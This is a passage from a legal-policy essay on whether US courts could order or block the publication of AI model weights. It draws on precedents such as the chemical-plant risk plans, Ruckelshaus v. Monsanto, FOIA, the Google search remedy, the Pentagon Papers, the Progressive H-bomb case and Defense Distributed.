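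Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Gonzalez Rogers suggested the appeal would be difficult because the jury had decided a question of fact on substantial evidence. Even if Musk wins, the appeals court would probably send the case back for a decision on the merits before any court considered the remedy.

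An attorney general might do better as the plaintiff. Dana Brakman Reiser, a specialist in non-profit law, told Fortune (2024) that generally only a charity's directors or an attorney general can bring this kind of suit. An attorney general who sued over a broken promise of openness would not be suspected of wanting a competitor's secrets. But the attorneys general of California and Delaware have had that chance with OpenAI and instead negotiated over who would control the company.

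The case also shows that an order's effect depends on its timing. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. By the time of the verdict, anyone could download much better models, so publishing GPT-4's weights would have added very little risk, and little benefit except to researchers who study old models. The injunction Musk sought in 2026 would have been more useful and more dangerous, because it covered models OpenAI had not yet built.

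### The Free Software Foundation's demand

The Free Software Foundation campaigns for software that everyone may run, study, change and share. In March 2026, its demand of Anthropic went further than Musk's. It wants the company to give every user its complete training data, weights, training settings and source code, according to Boing Boing's *Free Software Foundation demands freedom from Anthropic, not money*. Each user could then pass everything on, so this would amount to publication.

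The demand arose from a lawsuit by authors whose books Anthropic had downloaded from pirate libraries, which the company settled for $1.5 billion. One of the books was *Free as in Freedom*, a biography of the foundation's founder, Richard Stallman. The foundation holds the copyright and offers the book under a licence that lets anyone use it freely but requires derivative works to stay free (Suber, 2026, *FSF Requests Anthropic to Release AI Models Under Free License*). The foundation did not sue, but wrote that if it ever joined such a case and found that someone had violated its licence, it would request "user freedom as compensation" (quoted in Slashdot, *FSF Threatens Anthropic Over Infringed Copyright*).

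Licences of this kind are known as copyleft. Copyright lets the author of a program forbid others to copy or adapt it. Under a copyleft licence the author permits both, on condition that anyone who distributes an adapted version shares it on the same terms. Someone who breaks the condition loses the permission, and further copying then infringes the copyright.

To turn this into an order to publish a model, the foundation would have to show that Anthropic needed its permission to train on the book. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled in the authors' case that training on lawfully obtained books was fair use (Crouch, 2025, *Anthropic Settles the Authors’ Class Action on Training Data*). Fair use requires no licence, so a company that relies on it can ignore the licence's conditions. Alsup treated pirated copies differently, but that helps the foundation less than it helps other authors,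 because the foundation's licence already let anybody copy the book. Other judges may disagree with Alsup about training, and because the case settled, no appeal court will review his ruling.

The foundation would also have to show that the model is a derivative work of the book. Anthropic used millions of books. If the copyright holder of one book could force the model's release, a model built partly from the other owners' work would be given away without their consent, and some of them had demanded the opposite. A court could hardly grant one copyright holder a remedy that might wrong the rest.

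Even if it won on both points, the foundation might not get the weights. The usual remedies for infringement are damages and an order to stop. A company that has broken a copyleft licence can normally choose between sharing its work and ceasing to distribute it, and Anthropic does not ordinarily distribute its weights to anyone. The foundation's case against Cisco fits this pattern. In December 2008 it announced that it was suing Cisco over software in the company's Linksys products (Free Software Foundation, 2008). It told its volunteers that this was the first time it had sued to make a company comply, and that it wanted Cisco to meet its obligations in future. The case settled the next year without a judge ordering Cisco to publish anything. Cisco agreed to appoint someone to supervise its compliance and paid the foundation.

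In 2021 the Software Freedom Conservancy sued the television maker Vizio as a buyer of its televisions, asking for source code instead of money. It argues that a copyleft licence is also a contract, which the people it was meant to benefit can enforce by specific performance. In 2022 a federal judge agreed that this was a contract claim and sent it back to a California court. The argument fits a hosted model less well than source code sold in a product, because the hosted model's customer receives only answers.

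Programmers have also made a contract argument about AI, in a suit against GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over a code generator trained on public repositories. National Law Review's *Court Rules in Landmark AI Code Generator Case* reported that the judge let their claim for breach of open-source licences continue but struck out their requests for unjust enrichment and punitive damages. In 2026 the Ninth Circuit affirmed a dismissal in the case, ruling that the programmers had not given enough notice that they would pursue a theory about what goes into an AI system, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*. The appeal court therefore left open whether training a model on copyleft code can breach the licence.

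Copyleft would be a stronger ground for ordering release if a developer had knowingly accepted it. Suppose a company takes an open-weight model whose licence requires anyone who improves it to publish the improved weights, fine-tunes it, and sells the result. The company has agreed to a specific condition about a specific file, so a court could enforce it without deciding how much the model derives from each of a million books. The court would still have to consider whether the improved model was dangerous.

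### Worst-case accidents at chemical plants

Congress has already dealt with information that the public had a right to see but terrorists might also want. The Clean Air Act amendments of 1990 required plants that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals to write risk management plans. Each plan includes a worst-case scenario, an estimate of how far a toxic cloud or explosion could reach if the largest tank failed and how many people live within that distance. The law made the plans public so that residents and local officials could press plants to become safer.

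The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at first intended to post the plans online. The FBI and the chemical industry objected that a searchable national database would show an attacker which plants could kill the most people. The EPA agreed to leave the scenarios off its website, but anyone could still request the whole database under the Freedom of Information Act and post it. About 15,000 plants were due to file by 21 June 1999, and Congress acted within seven weeks of that date.

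The Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act, which President Clinton signed on 5 August 1999, exempted the scenarios from information requests for a year. During that year the government had to assess how much internet publication would increase the risk of crime and terrorism, and how much public access would encourage plants to prevent accidents. It then had to write rules that took account of both. The Justice Department concluded that online publication would help terrorists choose targets, and the EPA concluded that public access would probably make accidents rarer and less severe.

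Under the rules of August 2000, anyone can read the scenarios on paper in at least 50 federal reading rooms. Visitors show identification and may see the scenarios for up to ten plants a month anywhere in the country, as well as those for plants near their home or workplace. They may take notes but not photocopy or remove the documents. Local emergency planners have wider access, and officials who leak the scenarios can be prosecuted. A plant can release its own scenario, which ends the restrictions on it.

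This statute closely follows the argument for waiting. Congress paused a disclosure that it couldn't have reversed, set a time limit, said what it wanted to learn, and then allowed a form of access that the government could tighten later. After the attacks of September 2001, the EPA removed the rest of the plans from its website, but a watchdog group that already had copies of many of them kept them online. The scenarios had never been on the internet, so nobody had to try to get them back.

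### Pesticide data

Companies that want to sell a pesticide in the United States must give the EPA studies of its effects on health and the environment. In 1978 Congress allowed the agency to rely on one company's data when it considered a competitor's product, and to disclose safety data to the public even if they contained trade secrets. Monsanto, which had spent more than $23 million on its studies, sued, and a trial judge blocked the disclosures.

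In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court reversed the trial judge. It held that trade secrets are property, which the government may not take without fair compensation, and that disclosure destroys them. But whether disclosing Monsanto's data was a taking depended on what the government had promised. From 1972 to 1978 the law had guaranteed confidentiality, so disclosing data submitted in those years could be a taking. A company that submitted data after 1978 had no such claim, because it knew the disclosure conditions and accepted them in exchange for permission to sell its product.

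The Court also held that Monsanto could not stop a disclosure that Congress had authorised for a public purpose, and could only seek compensation afterwards. This is probably the best precedent for ordering release, because the justices knew that disclosure was irreversible and allowed it anyway.

But Congress had set some limits on disclosure. The agency generally could not reveal manufacturing processes, and anyone who asked for the data had to affirm that they would not pass it to a foreign or multinational pesticide maker. Competitors could rely on the studies in their own applications without seeing them, usually after the original company had had ten years of sole use. For some time after that, they had to pay the original company, and an arbitrator set the price if the companies could not agree.

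States have had less success when they offered nothing in return. Massachusetts passed a law requiring cigarette makers to list each brand's ingredients and allowing the state to publish the lists. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeal court struck it down as an unlawful taking of trade secrets. Musk's own AI company has used the same constitutional argument against a California law that makes AI developers publish a summary of their training data. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that a judge refused to block the law and that California has asked the Ninth Circuit to uphold that decision. The argument would be stronger against a law that made companies publish weights, because weights are far more valuable than a summary of training data. If a court were instead enforcing a developer's own promise, the argument would be weaker, since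 the developer gave up its secrecy voluntarily.

### Freedom of information

The Freedom of Information Act is the closest precedent to publishing weights, because a judge cannot let a requester see a document on condition that he keep it to himself. Anyone may ask for a federal agency's records without giving a reason. In a 2004 case about photographs of a dead official, the Supreme Court noted that information released to one person under the Act belongs to everyone.

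Nine exemptions therefore have to provide all the protection before release. They include exemptions for classified information, trade secrets and other confidential business information, records that another statute protects, and law-enforcement records whose release could endanger someone's life. No exemption applies solely because release would be dangerous. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), a resident of Washington State asked for maps showing how far an explosion at a naval weapons store could reach. The Navy refused for safety reasons, citing an exemption for internal personnel rules. The Supreme Court ruled that the exemption did not cover the maps, whatever the risk, and suggested that the Navy try other exemptions or ask Congress for help. Congress gave the Defense Department a new exemption before the end of the year.

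A developer that lends its weights to a government laboratory for testing could probably rely on the exemption for business secrets. An agency would find it harder to withhold a model it trained itself, because that exemption protects only information that the government got from someone else. If a court decided that the weights were an agency record, the agency would have to classify the model or find another exemption, and after *Milner* it could not simply argue that the model was dangerous. The public-money argument applies most directly to these models, and Congress should settle whether they must be disclosed before someone requests one.

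### Google's search data

The most recent precedent concerns market power. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search, largely by paying to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. Having more users gave Google more data about which results people click on, which helped it improve faster than its rivals. In September 2025 Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser but ordered it to share some of this data with competitors.

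Google has to give "qualified competitors" a copy of part of its search index (the catalogue of web pages from which it draws its results) and some data about how people used those results. It can keep its advertising data. To qualify, a company must pose no risk to national security, show that it plans to compete with Google, and accept security standards and audits. AI companies can apply. A committee of technical experts advises on the standards, and Google must protect users' privacy before it hands over their data.

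Google appealed in January 2026 and asked Mehta to pause the sharing during the appeal. It argued that if it gave rivals its trade secrets and then won, it could not get them back. It did not ask him to pause the limits on its contracts, which a later court could lift. A developer ordered to publish its weights along with other remedies would make the same distinction between orders that can be reversed and orders that cannot.

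Google would still be in a better position than that developer. An appeal court could order a few audited companies to delete the data they had received, and inspectors could check that they had done so. The companies' engineers would remember some of what they had learned, and any ranking system they had improved with the data might keep the improvement. But search data also lose value as the web changes, so an unjustified disclosure would do less damage each year.

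| Information | Who could receive it | Limits | Could a later decision undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case chemical accidents | Visitors to reading rooms, emergency planners | Identification, monthly quota, no copies | Mostly, by closing the rooms |
| Pesticide safety data | The public, except foreign and multinational pesticide makers | Manufacturing processes mostly excluded | No, but the owner might get compensation |
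| Federal agencies' records | Anyone | Nine exemptions before release, none after | No |
| Google's search data | Qualified competitors | Security audits, privacy protection, no advertising data | Partly, by ordering deletion |

### How well the comparison fits

These precedents show that the law can compel disclosure even when it is irreversible. Neither the pesticide data nor documents released under the Freedom of Information Act can be made secret again. A developer therefore cannot defeat a claim for release merely by pointing out that published weights cannot be recalled.

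But none of the precedents required anyone to put a dangerous tool on the internet. Where Congress thought information could help someone kill large numbers of people, it let the public read the information but not copy it. The pesticide studies went to a wide audience because they tell people how to avoid harm. Some weights can also help people avoid harm, since defenders can use a model to repair software. But the same weights might also carry out an attack for someone, whereas a person who knows the blast radius of a chemical plant still has to carry out the attack himself.

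The comparison with *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* is weakest on the question of whom disclosure harms. Monsanto was the only party likely to suffer from the disclosure of its studies, so paying Monsanto could make up for the harm. A developer forced to publish a model could also be paid for its lost secrets, although the payment might be very large if the model cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. But that payment would not compensate third parties harmed by the model's release, such as a hospital whose computers someone used the model to attack.

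The decision-makers also differed. Congress decided how to handle the chemical scenarios after hearing from the FBI, and then waited for two departments to study the problem. A judge in a private lawsuit hears mainly from the parties. In *Musk v. OpenAI*, the parties were a company that wanted to keep its models and a competitor who wanted them opened, and neither had much reason to present careful evidence on how criminals might use the weights. A lawsuit is therefore a poor way to find out whether a model is safe to publish unless the judge seeks outside help. The judge can invite experts, as Mehta did with his committee, and could ask an agency such as CAISI to test the model first.

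In one respect, weights are easier to disclose safely than the older kinds of information. A visitor to a reading room can write down the size of a chemical tank but not a trillion numbers. Researchers who study a model on machines that the developer or a court controls can leave with a good understanding of it without being able to run it elsewhere.

### Remedies short of publication

A judge who finds that a developer has broken a promise, a licence or competition law can order several remedies other than publication of the weights, and a later court could reverse most of them.

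The simplest remedy is money. It suits a donor who wants his contribution back or a copyright owner who wants a fee, and a company that wins its appeal can recover the payment. But it serves the public poorly unless the judge directs the money to something with the same purpose as the promise, such as grants for open research.

If the developer wrongly excluded competitors, the judge can order a licence to named parties, as Mehta did. Each recipient adds some risk of a leak. At the 1% chance per recipient assumed earlier, the chance of a leak is about 5% with five recipients and 63% with 100. A judge could lower the risk further by letting competitors use the model through the developer's servers at a fixed price, much as pesticide makers rely on each other's studies without reading them.

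Free or cheap hosted access might also satisfy a promise to make technology "available to the public". Musk complained in 2024 that OpenAI charged people to use GPT-4, and an order to remove the charge would have answered that complaint without releasing the weights. Hosted access would not satisfy someone who was promised the right to study and change the model. A technical paper would come closer, but once people have read it, publishing it is as irreversible as publishing the weights, and a detailed enough paper could help others build the same dangerous model.

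Under a protective order, a few people can inspect secret material for a particular purpose, and the court can punish them if they reveal it. Courts routinely use these orders in software disputes, where experts often read source code on a computer with no internet connection. In the copyright cases against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company to give the plaintiffs 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, for use only in the litigation. Inspectors can establish whether a developer copied something or lied about a safety test. The wider public does not see the material, but the inspectors' conclusions can be published.

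Depositing the weights with a trustee protects the plaintiff while the case continues. Companies that depend on a supplier's software often make the supplier leave a copy of the source code with a third party, who hands it over if the supplier goes bankrupt. A trustee could hold a model's weights in the same way, so that the developer could not delete them before judgment. After the last appeal, the trustee would publish or return them. The main danger is theft, and a trustee who held the best models of several companies would be an obvious target.

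Finally, a judge can order publication but postpone it. The patent office similarly waits until 18 months after an inventor files an application before it normally publishes it, and the government can keep the application secret for longer if publication would endanger national security. An order about weights could take effect when an equivalent open model appears, or a year after the developer stops selling the model, unless new tests show a serious danger. The public would get an older model than it was promised. That may be enough for a research archive or a minority-language project, but a company hoping to compete with the developer would gain very little.

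## The argument against court orders that cannot be undone, and the free-speech reply

If a plaintiff asks a judge to order the publication of a model's weights, the developer can argue that the judge should refuse, or at least wait until every appeal is over, because no later court could undo the publication. US courts already accept much of this argument while a case is going on. They are far less receptive when a government uses it to stop somebody from publishing, because the First Amendment protects freedom of speech and of the press.

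### Irreparable harm before a case is over

A lawsuit can take years, and one side may do something irreversible in the meantime. The other side can ask for a preliminary injunction to prevent it. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court required the party asking for one to show that they will probably win the case and probably suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, that the balance of hardship favours them, and that the injunction is in the public interest. Harm is irreparable if neither money nor a later order can put it right.

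Irreparable harm is necessary for a preliminary injunction but not sufficient. The environmental group in *Winter* said that the Navy's sonar exercises injured whales, but it lost because the Court thought the public interest in training sailors to detect submarines plainly mattered more.

Someone who has lost in court and wants to appeal can ask for a stay. Under *Nken v. Holder* (2009), the judge considers how strong the appeal is, whether the person would suffer irreparable harm without a stay, whether a stay would substantially hurt anyone else, and where the public interest lies. The first two factors matter most.

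In the case of Jean Marc Nken, a Cameroonian facing deportation, the Court remarked that deportation is not always irreparable, because people who win their appeals can come back with the government's help. The Court relied on the government's brief for this. Three years later, the government wrote to the Court that it was not confident its arrangements had worked as consistently as the brief implied. A judge should likewise ask for evidence if a party gives assurances that hosting platforms can simply take a model's weights down.

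A developer can often show irreparable harm without proving that its model is dangerous, because publication would end the weights' trade secret protection. In a 1984 case, the federal appeal court in New York wrote that a trade secret, once lost, is "lost forever". But in *Faiveley v. Wabtec* (2009), the same court said that judges should not presume irreparable harm if a competitor will use the secret but keep it from everyone else, because money may be enough to compensate the owner. An order to license weights to one rival under strict security is therefore easier to justify before the end of a case than an order to publish them.

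For the same reason, appeal courts often pause orders to disclose information. In the 1970s the *Providence Journal*, a Rhode Island newspaper, sued for the FBI's records of its illegal bugging of Raymond Patriarca, a reputed Mafia boss. A trial judge ordered the FBI to hand them over. The appeal court paused the order in 1979, reasoning that the newspaper would lose only time by waiting, while the FBI could never make the records confidential again. Later that year the court ruled for the FBI. Without the pause, the newspaper would already have had records it had no right to. Google relied on similar reasoning when it asked for a pause in sharing its search data.

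Courts do not always pause disclosure, however. In *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to give companies an automatic right to appeal immediately when a judge orders them to reveal confidential conversations with their lawyers. It reasoned that if the judge turned out to be wrong, an appeals court could order a new trial without the material. Although a new trial would make the verdict fair, it would not make the conversations secret again.

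### When the final order is the irreversible one

Judge Richard Posner put the decision about a preliminary injunction into a formula in *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986). A judge should grant the injunction if

*P* × *H*ₚ > (1 − *P*) × *H*_d

where *P* is the probability that the person asking for it will win the case, *H*ₚ is the harm he suffers if the judge wrongly refuses, and *H*_d is the harm to the other side if the judge wrongly agrees.

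Suppose a donor asks a judge to make a developer publish its weights before the trial. If a wrongful delay would do 10 units of harm and a wrongful publication 50, the judge should order publication only if the donor's chance of winning is above five in six, or about 83%. But if the model will be almost worthless by the end of the trial, a wrongful delay might do 40 units of harm, which would lower the threshold to five in nine, or about 56%. Irreversibility therefore does not always favour the developer, even before trial.

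Once the donor has won the last appeal, *P* is 1, and the formula favours publication however harmful it would be. That can't be right for a dangerous model. The formula fails here because the 50 may include two kinds of loss. Publishing the developer's secrets wrongs the developer only if the donor had no right to the release. But a hospital attacked with the model suffers just as much if the donor had that right. Waiting for the last appeal therefore protects people against mistakes about the law, but not about how dangerous the model is.

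A judge can consider the danger when deciding whether to order publication. Under *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a judge must consider the public interest before granting a permanent injunction, and specific performance is also at the judge's discretion. Normally, a federal court can also revise a final order later, releasing a party from it if it has become unfair to keep applying. A developer ordered to offer hosted access for ten years could return in the third year with evidence of serious misuse and ask for a change. If it had instead been ordered to publish the weights and had done so, there would be no continuing order for the judge to change.

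A later court can sometimes partly remedy a disclosure. In *Church of Scientology v. United States* (1992), the tax authorities had already obtained tapes that the church said were confidential. The Supreme Court let the church's appeal continue because a judge could still order the government to return or destroy its copies. That remedy was available because the government held the copies and was a party to the case. Once a model's weights have spread around the world, the same order against the plaintiff would achieve almost nothing.

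These arguments support requiring a judge to examine the danger separately before ordering publication, but not refusing every irreversible order. Courts already issue irreversible orders when they require people to demolish buildings or agencies to release records, and a judge who refused all such orders on principle would let a developer break any promise to publish.

### The presumption against stopping publication

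The FBI's records on Patriarca came back to court in 1985, after he had died and the FBI had given the records to the *Providence Journal*. His son asked a judge to forbid publication, and the judge did so for a few days while he considered the matter. The newspaper published a story the next day, and the judge convicted it of contempt. In 1986 the appeals court threw out the conviction because the order was obviously unconstitutional.

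The same court that had paused the disclosure in 1979 ruled that a judge could not pause publication even briefly, although publication was just as irreversible. The newspaper was still asking for the records in 1979, but by 1985 it had them, and the order against publishing them was a prior restraint, which is a ban imposed before publication. Courts apply a heavy presumption that prior restraints are unconstitutional, and anyone who wants one has to overcome it.

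The leading case is *New York Times v. United States* (1971). On 15 June, the government obtained a temporary order stopping the *Times* from printing more of the Pentagon Papers. On 30 June, the Supreme Court ruled against the government by six votes to three, but the six gave different reasons. Justice Potter Stewart, joined by Justice Byron White, wrote the standard now quoted most often. He ruled against the government because he could not say that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people".

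To meet this standard, irreversible damage must also be nearly certain, follow directly from publication, and come soon. A model that could help a criminal break into a power grid might do irreparable damage, but only if someone obtains it, decides to use it and succeeds. Most evidence about model weights concerns what people could do with them, which falls far short of showing that damage would "surely" follow. The standard might still allow an order against publishing a model that tests had shown could carry out a devastating attack almost unaided.

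White also doubted that an injunction against two newspapers would prevent the damage, because many people already had access to the papers. He suggested that the government could instead prosecute the newspapers after publication if they had broken a criminal law. Punishment afterwards suits a democracy better than an injunction, because the public has seen what the government wanted to hide and a jury can decide whether it was harmful. It is a weaker substitute in the case of weights, because the model will continue to work for everyone who has a copy even if the developer is jailed.

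Defenders of free speech can answer that every publication is irreversible. Nobody could make readers forget the Pentagon Papers. If irreversibility were enough to justify a prior restraint, governments could restrain any publication. They can add that officials tend to exaggerate the danger. Erwin Griswold, who had argued the government's case in 1971, wrote in 1989 that he had never seen any trace of a threat to national security from the publication.

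The *Times*'s lawyer, Alexander Bickel, also faced a hard question when Stewart asked him to suppose that publication would cause the deaths of a hundred young soldiers. Bickel conceded that his humanity would then overcome his more abstract devotion to the First Amendment. Few people believe that the right to publish is absolute, so the dispute is mostly about how much proof a judge should demand.

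### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 a judge thought the stakes in one case were high enough to justify blocking publication. The journalist Howard Morland had written an article for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. He had worked it out from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants, without access to classified papers. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret even if a private citizen discovers it.

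In *United States v. Progressive*, Judge Robert Warren weighed the harm he could do by ruling wrongly for either side. A mistaken ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe its First Amendment rights, but a mistaken ruling against the government could open the way to "thermonuclear annihilation for us all", which would end the right to publish as well. On 26 March he granted a preliminary injunction. He accepted that nobody could use the article to build a bomb in a basement, but thought it might help a medium-sized country to build one sooner.

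Warren's comparison resembles the argument for waiting, but it leaves out the probabilities. If a judge only has to imagine a disaster, a large enough one will outweigh any loss of free speech. To decide well, Warren also had to estimate how likely the article was to help a country that already had scientists, an atomic bomb and the necessary materials, and how soon such a country would have found the answer anyway.

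The second estimate soon became easier. In May a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a government report with relevant design information on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who opposed the government's case, then described what he knew about the bomb in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. On 16 September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed the letter. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue.

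The government's lawsuit delayed the article by about six months, but it also helped provoke the letter that defeated the suit. There is no public evidence that any country used the article to build a hydrogen bomb, which makes Warren's fear look exaggerated. But the article was unusually hard to use, because a reader still needed a nuclear weapons programme. Someone who downloads a model needs only a computer powerful enough to run it.

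### Gun files on the internet

The closest parallel to publishing weights is publishing computer files for making guns. Defense Distributed, a Texas non-profit, began posting such files for free in 2012. One set let anyone with a 3D printer make the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. On 8 May 2013 the State Department told the group to remove its files, saying that letting foreigners download them was an unlicensed export of weapons data. By then people had downloaded the Liberator files hundreds of thousands of times. The group complied and applied for permission, but the department took almost two years to reject most of its requests.

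Defense Distributed sued and asked for a preliminary injunction to let it publish while the case continued. The trial judge refused. On appeal, Judge W. Eugene Davis wrote for two of the three judges in *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (2016). He assumed that the company was suffering irreparable harm and asked which side would be worse off if the court made a mistake. He did not decide whether the files were speech or whether the government was violating the First Amendment.

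If the court refused the injunction and the company later won, the government would have violated the company's rights, "but only temporarily". If the court granted the injunction and the company later lost, the files posted in the meantime "would remain online essentially forever" on foreign websites, so the preliminary injunction would in effect be permanent for those files. Davis therefore upheld the refusal.

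The company pointed out that the original files were already on The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site. Davis answered that the company wanted to publish many new files, so most of the potential harm was still to come. He also rejected the dissent's point that the world was already "awash with small arms", writing that it was "not yet awash with the ability to make untraceable firearms anywhere" with almost no technical skill. A judge could apply this argument about marginal risk to a new model much more capable than those already public.

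Judge Edith Jones dissented. She thought a court could not weigh the harms properly without first asking how likely the company was to win, and she thought it was very likely. The majority put the burden on the company because it was asking for the injunction, whereas in the Pentagon Papers case the government had to justify the restraint. Jones wrote that the government had offered little more than the words "national security". The government also conceded that the company could share the same data at conferences and in libraries inside the United States, where foreigners could see it too. And the technology had advanced without Defense Distributed, as other people had published designs for handguns that fired six or eight shots.

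She also argued that the company's loss should not count as temporary, because even a short loss of free speech is legally irreparable and this one had lasted more than three years. When the full Fifth Circuit declined to rehear the case, dissenting judges repeated the point and accused the panel of treating "national security" as "a magic spell".

The objection to the word "temporary" is even stronger for AI models, because a leading model published three years late has lost nearly all its value, while a gun design published that late still makes the same gun. A judge applying Davis's comparison to a model would therefore have to weigh two permanent losses. The loss from publishing might still be much greater, but the judge would need evidence about the particular model to show it. Davis did not need such evidence because he could assume that one side's loss would end.

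The Fifth Circuit's decision did not keep the files off the internet for long. In June 2018 the State Department settled, agreeing to let the company publish from 27 July. A group of states sued, and on 31 July a federal judge in Seattle blocked the change. Judge Cheryl Ann Krause (2026) writes in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* that the company then removed the files from its website, sold them by post on memory sticks from August to November, and resumed distributing them online in 2020. It now screens its customers and excludes people abroad and most people in New Jersey. In November 2018 that state made it a crime to send such files to residents who have no manufacturer's licence.

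Davis was therefore right that published files would never go away, and Jones was right that the restriction would not keep such designs from people who wanted them. The government did limit what one well-known publisher offered to foreigners. A similar order against an AI developer would be more effective if few others could train an equivalent model. Many hobbyists can design a plastic pistol, but very few companies can afford to train a leading model.

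### Whether weights are speech

The free-speech argument applies fully only if weights are speech. Its supporters rely mainly on two cases from the 1990s, when the US government controlled the export of encryption software as a weapon. In one, Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department refused to let him publish the source code or the paper describing it, according to an article in Lawfare, a website on law and national security.

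In 1999 two of three judges on a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for Bernstein. They held that encryption source code, the version of a program that people write and read, was expressive because cryptographers used it to explain and test ideas. They expressed no opinion on object code, the version that a machine runs. The court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place, so *Bernstein* is not a binding precedent. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit went further and held that the First Amendment protects source code. The case involved a law professor who wanted to post encryption code to show his students how computers work. The court compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate.

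The government relaxed the encryption rules in 2000, and strong encryption became part of ordinary online shopping and banking. Supporters of open weights can fairly cite encryption as an irreversible release that officials feared and that now benefits almost everyone. But encryption mainly helps people protect themselves, so its history is a less useful guide to the effects of releasing a model that is good at breaking into computers.

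Weights are harder to classify than source code because nobody reads billions of numbers to learn what a developer thinks. NTIA recorded an argument from the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, that weights are like object code because they communicate information to a computer, and that people have a protected interest in publishing them. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit held that a programmer's commands to a computer are never protected speech. The court also protected code that one programmer sends to another, including object code. Researchers who exchange weights to study them could claim the same protection.

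An essay in Lawfare argues that language models are themselves "pure speech" because of what they are made of and how developers make them. If so, a court would apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling need. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues instead that weights generally express nothing, and that a law can restrict them because of what they do. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues in *AI outputs are not protected speech* (2024) that a model's answers are not its developer's speech any more than a child's words are her parents' speech. But he accepts that the First Amendment gives weaker protection to tools that help people speak.

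The second view is more convincing for most uses of weights. A person can read the Pentagon Papers and decide what to do about them, while a model can write an attack for someone who understands neither the model nor the attack. But this does not make every restriction lawful. For example, a government that banned a model because its output criticised the president would be suppressing ideas, whatever the file contained.

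In February 2026, after years of procedural disputes in the New Jersey gun-file case, Judge Krause of the Third Circuit adopted a test that would fit this mixture. The court held that code is not automatically protected as speech. A judge has to look at what kind of code it is, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, for what purpose, and what, if anything, the code expresses. Krause noted that an act can communicate an idea without being protected by the Constitution, and gave the example of kicking someone in the shins. Defense Distributed lost because its complaint had not explained what its files did or expressed.

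Applied to weights, this test might protect a scientist who publishes a small model to show how it stores facts, but not a company that uploads a product. But the two may publish identical files. If a court protects the scientist's publication, everyone else gets the model too, including people with no interest in science. One solution would be to protect the scientist's paper fully and give other researchers supervised access to the weights, though some of them could not then repeat the work independently.

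The Supreme Court may settle part of this. In August, Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked it to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative computer code without further proof that the code is expressive. New Jersey had decided not to respond, but the Court told it to do so by 26 October (Edwards, 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*). A single justice can make such a request.

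Even if the Court rules that weights are speech, governments could still restrict some of them. The courts in *Junger* and *Corley* both chose intermediate scrutiny, a less demanding test for laws aimed at what code does. The Sixth Circuit sent *Junger* back to the trial court without deciding whether the encryption rules passed that test. The Second Circuit applied the test in *Corley* and upheld a law restricting software for unlocking DVDs.

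Developers could also use the free-speech argument against an order to publish. If releasing weights is speech, then forcing a company to release them is compelled speech, which the First Amendment also restricts. A company that had promised to publish would have a weaker case. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not excuse newspapers from paying for a broken promise to a source, because the law that enforces promises applies to everyone.

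### A licensing system that might survive in court

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, writes that it is unclear whether weights are speech. He proposes that the government include First Amendment protections in any system that licenses weights, without waiting for that question to be settled.

The Supreme Court set out the basic protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. A censor may delay a film only for a short, fixed time before a court reviews the decision. The court must decide promptly, and the censor, rather than the filmmaker, must go to court and prove that a ban is justified. Other cases add that officials must follow clear standards. In her gun-files dissent, Jones argued that the export rules met none of these requirements. The department had taken almost two years despite a 45-day deadline, it could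 refuse a licence whenever it thought refusal "advisable", and Congress had barred courts from reviewing some of its decisions.

A licence for weights could follow *Freedman* quite closely. An agency might have 30 days to test a model, and would then have to let the developer publish or ask a judge for an order blocking publication. The judge could examine dangerous evidence in private and rule within a few weeks. The 30-day deadline is plausible, since CAISI's assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 took about three weeks each.

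Irreversibility makes one of these protections, the deadline, risky. When a film censor misses it, some people see an indecent film, but if an agency misses the deadline for a dangerous model because its testers are ill or its computers fail, the developer may publish and nobody can correct the mistake. A law could reduce this risk by letting a judge grant one short extension when the agency shows a specific reason for concern. Unlimited extensions would bring back the two-year delay that Jones complained about.

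The protections also help people who care only about safety. If Congress passes a licensing law without them and a court strikes it down, developers can immediately publish every model the agency has refused, and a better law a year later will not undo those releases. A slightly weaker system that survives in court could therefore prevent more harm than a stricter one that does not. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that recent rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

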